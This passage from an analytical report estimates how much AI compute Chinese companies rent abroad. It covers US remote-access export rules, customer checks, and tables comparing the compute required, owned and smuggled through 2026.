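*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) gives existing providers 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. This grace period probably doesn't help a company that had only reserved future capacity, because new chips for its use would need a licence first. The reservations made in early November are therefore evidence of demand and shouldn't be added to the supply of rented compute.

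The threshold, about 220 B300s, is low enough to cover every case in the table with a known size. INF Tech's cluster is roughly ten times that. According to Morrison Foerster, linked data centres count together, so operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across several connected sites. The rule also applies when an operator switches existing chips from other customers to Chinese customers.

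Oracle could still install chips in Malaysia for other customers, because American companies that meet reporting conditions are exempt from the new licence requirement for shipments there. Under the remote-access control, it would need a licence to supply ByteDance with significant compute from those chips. But that control exempts commercial recommendation systems, and ByteDance runs some of the largest in the world, so ByteDance may be able to keep some foreign capacity for recommending videos while losing access for training language models.

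BIS will decide on licences case by case, so it is too early to say how much rented compute will survive. An operator that keeps serving Chinese customers without a licence risks losing its future supply of chips. New capacity has already become harder to get. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, though it was unclear for how long. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), an AFP story, cites experts who said the restrictions were reducing Chinese access to chips in the short term.

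### The Remote Access Security Act and customer checks

The Act would still matter if the Senate passed it, because the November rule probably leaves renting inside the United States largely untouched. The rule works through exports and transfers of chips abroad. The Act would redefine exports to include remote access, which would let BIS regulate cloud services in American data centres too. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead. An earlier version of the bill passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The current version would allow BIS to restrict access but not require it to.

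Such controls depend on providers knowing who their customers are. The Biden administration proposed customer-identification rules for cloud companies in January 2024, and ChinaTalk argues for adopting them, partly because they would produce data that estimators lack. The November rule already requires data centres to investigate whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control their customers.

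Identifying who uses rented compute can be difficult. Tan points out that a customer can rent through shell companies, hide its location or divide a large job among several providers. Deutscher describes an investigation which found that RiCloud AI, a Californian company with preferred access to Nvidia's chips, belongs to a group based in Shenzhen. RiCloud had signed a $120 million deal to lease servers to a Taiwanese whisky company that had made a profit of $609,000 the year before. A provider that checked only the customer's name and country would not know who was going to use the chips.

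Critics of cloud controls say these checks would be expensive and could push foreign data centres towards Chinese hardware. They also argue that Chinese use of American clouds lets US intelligence agencies see what Chinese labs are doing. Tan suggests starting with companies already under US restrictions and auditing customers whose use passes a threshold.

Even limited checks would improve the estimates. If providers had to report each quarter how many chips serve each Chinese customer, analysts could distinguish working capacity from planned capacity and wouldn't need to guess a multiplier for the providers covered. Licence applications under the November rule could give BIS some of this information by February 2027, but the public would benefit only if BIS published totals.

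## Measuring the gap and what it says about remote access

Nobody publishes how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad, but analysts can try to infer it by subtraction. If Chinese AI needs more compute than China owns, foreign data centres may supply the difference, which is the residual gap:

residual gap = compute required − compute owned

In ChinaTalk's two estimates of April 2026, Nick Corvino put the requirement at 2.79 million H100e and his colleague Aqib Zakaria put owned compute at 1.82 million, leaving a gap of 0.97 million. Zakaria had also estimated rented compute directly, at 1.03 million H100e, only 55,000 more than the gap.

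This match adds nothing to the agreement between the two totals. Zakaria's total is owned plus rented compute, so subtracting the same 1.82 million from both totals still leaves them 55,000 H100e apart.

### How much the agreement proves

Zakaria wrote in ChinaTalk that the convergence "suggests we may be on the right track". Corvino was more cautious and said they could both be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

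There is no reason to doubt that they worked separately, but even a wrong demand estimate had a fair chance of matching. If Corvino had picked a utilisation rate at random from his plausible range of 10% to 30%, his total would have been within 10% of Zakaria's about one time in five.

The utilisation rate may also have a supply estimate built into it, because estimating what share of China's chips is in use requires some idea of how many chips China has. Corvino took his range from conversations and from figures that others had proposed. If those people assumed a stock of two or three million H100e, using their rate would tend to give him a similar number.

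The two totals don't quite cover the same chips either. Corvino's 20% is a share of the chips China has bought, so his 2.79 million should be an estimate of owned compute. On that reading, his estimate is more than 50% higher than Zakaria's 1.82 million. The totals agree only if the 20% also applies to chips that Chinese companies rent.

Zakaria says he is confident in the total only to within an order of magnitude, which is far too imprecise for calculating the gap by subtraction. A 10% error in the requirement changes the gap by 29%, and a requirement 35% lower would eliminate it.

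### The gap under other assumptions

The next table, in millions of H100e, varies the main inputs. Two rows divide only running compute by 20%, which avoids counting idle chips twice.

| Assumptions | Required | Owned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk's two estimates | 2.79 | 1.82 | 1.0 |
| Epoch AI's figure for smuggled chips | 2.79 | 2.03 | 0.8 |
| Running compute ÷ 20% | 1.36 | 1.82 | Surplus of 0.5 |
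| Running compute ÷ 20%, with Epoch AI's smuggling figure | 1.36 | 2.03 | Surplus of 0.7 |
| 30% utilisation and the upper limit for owned compute | 1.86 | 2.99 | Surplus of 1.1 |
| 10% utilisation and the lower limit for owned compute | 5.58 | 1.52 | 4.1 |

The last two rows pair extremes that are unlikely to occur together. If every utilisation rate from 10% to 30% is equally likely, and owned compute has a 90% interval of 1.5 million to 3.0 million, about 90% of outcomes fall between a surplus of 0.5 million and a gap of 3 million. Roughly one outcome in five is a surplus. This calculation assumes Corvino's workloads are correct and uses his original division, so the real uncertainty is wider.

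With Corvino's division, the gap would close at a utilisation rate of 31% for ChinaTalk's owned stock, or 28% for the larger stock of 2.03 million. With the corrected division, those rates are 15% and 13%. Nobody has measured China's national utilisation rate well enough to say whether it is above or below these thresholds.

### Why a gap does not measure reliance

Even a well-measured gap would include every chip missing from the supply count. Epoch AI's interval for smuggled compute runs up to 1.6 million H100e, and a true figure of 1.42 million would close the 0.8 million gap without any rented chips. Counting the roughly 149,000 Ascend 910Cs that ChinaTalk may have left out would also reduce the gap by about 115,000 H100e.

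Subtraction also assumes that rented chips are idle as often as owned ones, which is unlikely. Many owned chips are in transit, in storage or waiting for a building, whereas a customer usually starts paying rent when the chips are ready to use. At the rent reported for late October 2026, leaving a rented B300 idle for a year would cost about $68,000, roughly an eighth of the American price of a new eight-chip server.

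Corvino's calculation can treat the two groups separately:

chips in service = 20% × owned compute + share in service × rented compute

His estimate requires 558,000 H100e in service. If 20% of the Chinese-owned stock estimated by ChinaTalk is in service, it supplies 364,000, and rented chips must supply the other 194,000. The total amount of rented compute this implies depends on what share of it is in service.

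| Share of rented chips in service | Rented compute needed (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 971,000 |
| 40% | 486,000 |
| 60% | 324,000 |
| 80% | 243,000 |

The gap matches Zakaria's direct count only in the top row. If 80% of the 1.03 million H100e he counted had been in service, those chips alone would have supplied 820,000 H100e, well above Corvino's estimate of what the whole country needed. Either Corvino underestimated the workloads or many of the rented chips were not yet running. Both are plausible, and Zakaria's count relied heavily on large projects still under construction.

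A mostly idle fleet also does not explain renting well. At 20% utilisation, about 1.46 million H100e of the compute China owns is idle. Renting another million H100e would take about $32 billion in commitments at the price Tencent agreed to pay in Japan, and companies would be unlikely to spend that much if the idle chips at home could do the same work. Either the fleet is busier than Corvino assumes, which would shrink the gap, or companies are renting for reasons other than the number of chips, such as speed, software or who owns them.

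A more direct measure of reliance is rented compute as a share of all accessible compute. With 2.03 million H100e of owned compute, the share is 34% using Zakaria's figure of 1.03 million rented H100e and 25% using the 670,000 that King considers likely. King also says a million H100e of rented compute would increase China's access by at least 80%, but the increase is about 50% if the starting stock includes smuggled chips. These percentages have the same weaknesses as the direct counts. They also give equal weight to chips that answer chatbot queries and chips that train a lab's next model.

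### Reliance on training chips

Chinese labs could depend heavily on foreign data centres even if China had a surplus of compute overall. Large training runs need fast chips with good software and fast links, and China owns few such chips that a company could buy legally. Corvino likewise thinks China may have ample compute for inference but still be constrained in training new models.

Legally imported H800s make up only 6% of the 2.03 million H100e, and the older A100s and A800s another 5%. Smuggled chips account for about a third. Most of the rest are H20s, which are slow at arithmetic, and Chinese chips.

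The next table compares the Nvidia chips best suited to training with Corvino's estimate that training clusters need 128,000 H100e. The last column doubles his estimate because training runs grew in 2026.

| Chips used for training | Available (H100e) | Balance if training needs 128,000 | Balance if it needs 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800s only | 116,000 | −12,000 | −140,000 |
| H800s, A100s and A800s | 217,000 | +89,000 | −39,000 |
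| The same plus smuggled chips | 877,000 | +749,000 | +621,000 |

Whether China has a quality gap therefore depends largely on which companies are willing to use smuggled chips. A company that fears American sanctions can get very little modern training hardware at home, though it could legally rent some abroad. One that accepts the risk can buy chips on the grey market. Reports about individual companies fit this pattern reasonably well. Alibaba and ByteDance, which both have large businesses abroad, seem to have trained their best models in South-East Asia, while DeepSeek allegedly used smuggled Blackwells.

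The surplus in the bottom row overstates what labs can use. Some of these chips run inference, and many belong to companies that don't train large models. Smuggled chips also tend to arrive in small lots. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, according to Epoch AI, and another described a single order for 2,000. A lab would need about ten of the smaller orders to assemble the 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells that probably trained Kimi K3, and would then have to link them into one cluster.

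Ascends could fill some of the quality gap, but the evidence on them is mixed. Epoch AI recounts that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Meituan's later LongCat 2.0 run shows that large runs on Chinese hardware are possible, though they take more chips and time.

Huawei responds by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix joins 384 chips at 0.4 terabytes per second each, while Nvidia's Blackwell racks join 72 at 0.9. A newer Huawei system, due in late 2026, will join 8,192. At that size, the speed between two chips depends on where they sit, so software has to keep most traffic between nearby chips. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well this works.

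Epoch AI expects Nvidia's per-chip lead over Chinese chips in 4-bit speed to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027. China could therefore close the gap in total compute by making more Ascends while the per-chip gap widened, especially for labs that want to train on the newest hardware.

Total compute can also make it hard to see reliance on foreign data centres, because final training runs are small next to the national stock. By Will DePue's estimates, the Blackwells that five leading Chinese models needed for their final runs equal about 1% of the compute China owns. If all of those chips were abroad, these models would have depended entirely on foreign data centres for their final runs, but the rentals would be far too small to show up in the residual gap.

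It is still unknown where those chips were. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, thinks the training may have happened outside China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

### What China added in 2026

Erich Grunewald's forecast of 320,000 B300-equivalents for 2026 had a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected 60% to come from licensed H200s, 25% from Ascends made in China, and the rest from smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad for Huawei through intermediaries. For scale, he estimated that 320,000 B300-equivalents could train about six models the size of xAI's Grok 4 at once, and that OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, alone would hold over 300,000.

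The table converts his forecast to H100e at the 8-bit ratio of 2.5 and compares it with later evidence.

| Source | Grunewald's forecast (H100e) | Later evidence (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 480,000 | 30,000 to 110,000 |
| Huawei | 200,000 | 630,000 to 880,000 |
| Other Chinese designers | Not listed | 105,000 to 180,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 120,000, including Ascends made illegally abroad | 480,000, if 2025's rate continued |
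| Total | 800,000 | 1.25 million to 1.65 million |

The later total equals 500,000 to 660,000 B300-equivalents, around the top of Grunewald's interval. Under regulators' TPP measure, which rates a B300 higher, the total is about 400,000 to 520,000, within the interval. Grunewald's estimate was therefore much too high for legal imports and much too low for domestic production, and the second error was probably larger.

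His forecast for Huawei was low partly because he expected a shortage of HBM to limit the number of Ascends. The Ascend 950PR avoids that limit, and in Epoch AI's model it alone supplies nearly twice what he forecast for all of Huawei's Chinese production. The smuggling figure is the weakest number in the table. If smuggling fell by half after the Supermicro arrests, the total would be 1.0 million to 1.4 million H100e.

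The H200s were little used in 2026 because they came so late. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that a US official told Congress Nvidia had sold none to China by 24 February. Most of the year's sales came after July, and Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes Nvidia's new management as clearly more cautious about China. With a four-month delay between sale and use, chips sold in October would come into use in February 2027. They belong in the owned stock at the end of 2026, but an analyst shouldn't assume that they ran any workloads that year.

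### The balance at the end of 2026

With these additions, China would own 3.3 million to 3.7 million H100e at the end of 2026, before losses. Corvino sketched three scenarios for demand at that date, multiplying inference by 2, 5 or 10, keeping training constant, and again assuming that only 20% of the fleet would be in use. His middle scenario follows the roughly fivefold annual growth in global token use.

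| Growth in inference | Chips needed in service (H100e) | Total fleet at 20% (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.99 million | 5 million |
| 5 times | 2.28 million | 11 million |
| 10 times | 4.44 million | 22 million |

These totals would exceed the 3.5 million H100e of owned compute by about 1.4 million, 7.9 million and 18.7 million H100e. Renting could not fill the larger two gaps. King found about 9 million H100e available to rent worldwide at the end of 2025, so the middle scenario would take nearly all of it and cost about $250 billion at Tencent's price. Corvino himself doubts that the highest numbers will be reached in 2026, noting that the upper end approaches the world's entire stock of 20 million H100e.

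The fixed 20% is the main reason the totals are so high. In the middle scenario, Chinese companies would put another 1.7 million H100e into service but also acquire another 6.9 million that sat idle. A company short of compute would try to switch on its idle chips before buying more, particularly when a new B300 server costs five or six times the American price.

Utilisation should also have risen in 2026 because China's owned stock grew more slowly, by a factor of about 1.7. If chips enter use four months after sale, 84% of that stock is in service, compared with 69% for a stock that triples in a year. Hoarding and lack of demand for poor chips could keep utilisation lower, but it is fairly clear that it rose.

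The next table shows how the balance changes with utilisation, assuming 3.5 million H100e of owned compute.

| Growth in inference | 20% in service | 40% in service | 60% in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Gap of 1.4 million | Surplus of 1.0 million | Surplus of 1.9 million |
| 5 times | Gap of 7.9 million | Gap of 2.2 million | Gap of 0.3 million |
| 10 times | Gap of 18.7 million | Gap of 7.6 million | Gap of 3.9 million |

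Official token counts suggest that growth falls between the top two rows. China's daily use rose by 40% between December 2025 and March 2026, and four such quarters would multiply it by about 3.8. At that rate, China would end the year 1.0 million H100e short if 40% of chips were in service, or have a surplus of 0.5 million if 60% were. CAICT's higher count for June implies much faster growth.

Thanks to caching and better software, the number of chips needed for inference probably grew by less than the token count. But Corvino kept training flat, and doubling it would require another 128,000 H100e in service. The evidence is too weak to say whether China had a total gap at the end of 2026, though the largest gaps in the table look implausible because they assume rapid growth while most chips sit idle.

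### What happens when one source closes

The balance also depends on how companies respond when they lose a source of chips. The H20 ban of April 2025 is the best-documented case. Nvidia sold about 58,000 H100e of H20s in the three months before sales stopped. Over roughly the next three months, grey-market vendors sold about 44,000 H100e of restricted chips, by Epoch AI's conversion. Measured by arithmetic speed, the reported smuggling replaced up to three quarters of the lost supply.

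Grey-market sales replaced much less of the lost capacity for inference. The lost H20s had the memory bandwidth of about 470,000 H100s. Grey-market sales totalled about 24,000 chips, which would have had an eighth of that bandwidth even if every one had matched a B300. Some of those chips would also have entered China without the ban, since smuggling was already widespread. Epoch AI notes that demand for grey-market chips seemed to fall when Washington lifted the ban in July, which supports the idea that buyers switch between H20s and grey-market chips. It is unclear whether demand recovered after Beijing blocked H20 imports.

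Beijing's restrictions on H200s led buyers to seek compute elsewhere. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that China would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. But Huawei was short of memory and could not easily make more chips. Buyers it could not supply had to turn to smugglers or foreign data centres, or go without, which probably contributed to the threefold rise in H200 server prices on the mainland.

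The November 2026 rule on remote access threatens the largest remaining outlet. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027, according to Technopolis News. At about $16,000 per H100e, based on Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 for a B300, that revenue would buy 2.8 million to 3.9 million H100e. TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reports a price rise of more than 15% for early 2027, which would lower the range to between 2.4 million and 3.4 million.

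Those amounts are two to four times ChinaTalk's estimate of total rentals by Chinese companies. They are probably a poor guide to rentals alone, because the forecast may include lost sales to other customers in the five countries that now need licences, and data centre revenue covers networking equipment as well as chips. Still, Jefferies evidently expected Chinese demand abroad to grow well beyond a million H100e.

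A hypothetical loss of half the rented compute in ChinaTalk's estimate, or 513,000 H100e, shows how hard replacement would be:

- Smuggling would have to roughly double from its estimated 2025 rate to replace this compute within a year. Buyers would get the right kind of chips, but at very high prices and without Nvidia's support.
- Huawei would have to raise its annual output by 58% to 81%, which it can't do quickly without more memory.
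- The H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would be enough, if there really are 600,000 of them. Nvidia has no current plans to ship more, so Beijing would have to release the existing chips.
- Companies could use more of what they already own. If 80% of the lost chips had been in service, China would need another 410,000 H100e in service at home, which would raise the share of a 3.5 million stock in use by about 12 percentage points.

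Idle chips are the easiest way to replace the lost amount of compute, but they would do little for a lab that had been training on rented Blackwells. A company might move its inference to Ascends and train on the Nvidia chips this frees. Much of the rule's effect would then be slower or smaller training runs, even if total compute in use barely changed.

Analysts who subtract 513,000 H100e of rented compute from a total but leave smuggling and domestic production unchanged would probably overstate the loss, because those sources could replace some of it. If smugglers moved some of the rented chips from Malaysia to Shenzhen, the residual gap would shrink, but China would have no more computing power than before.
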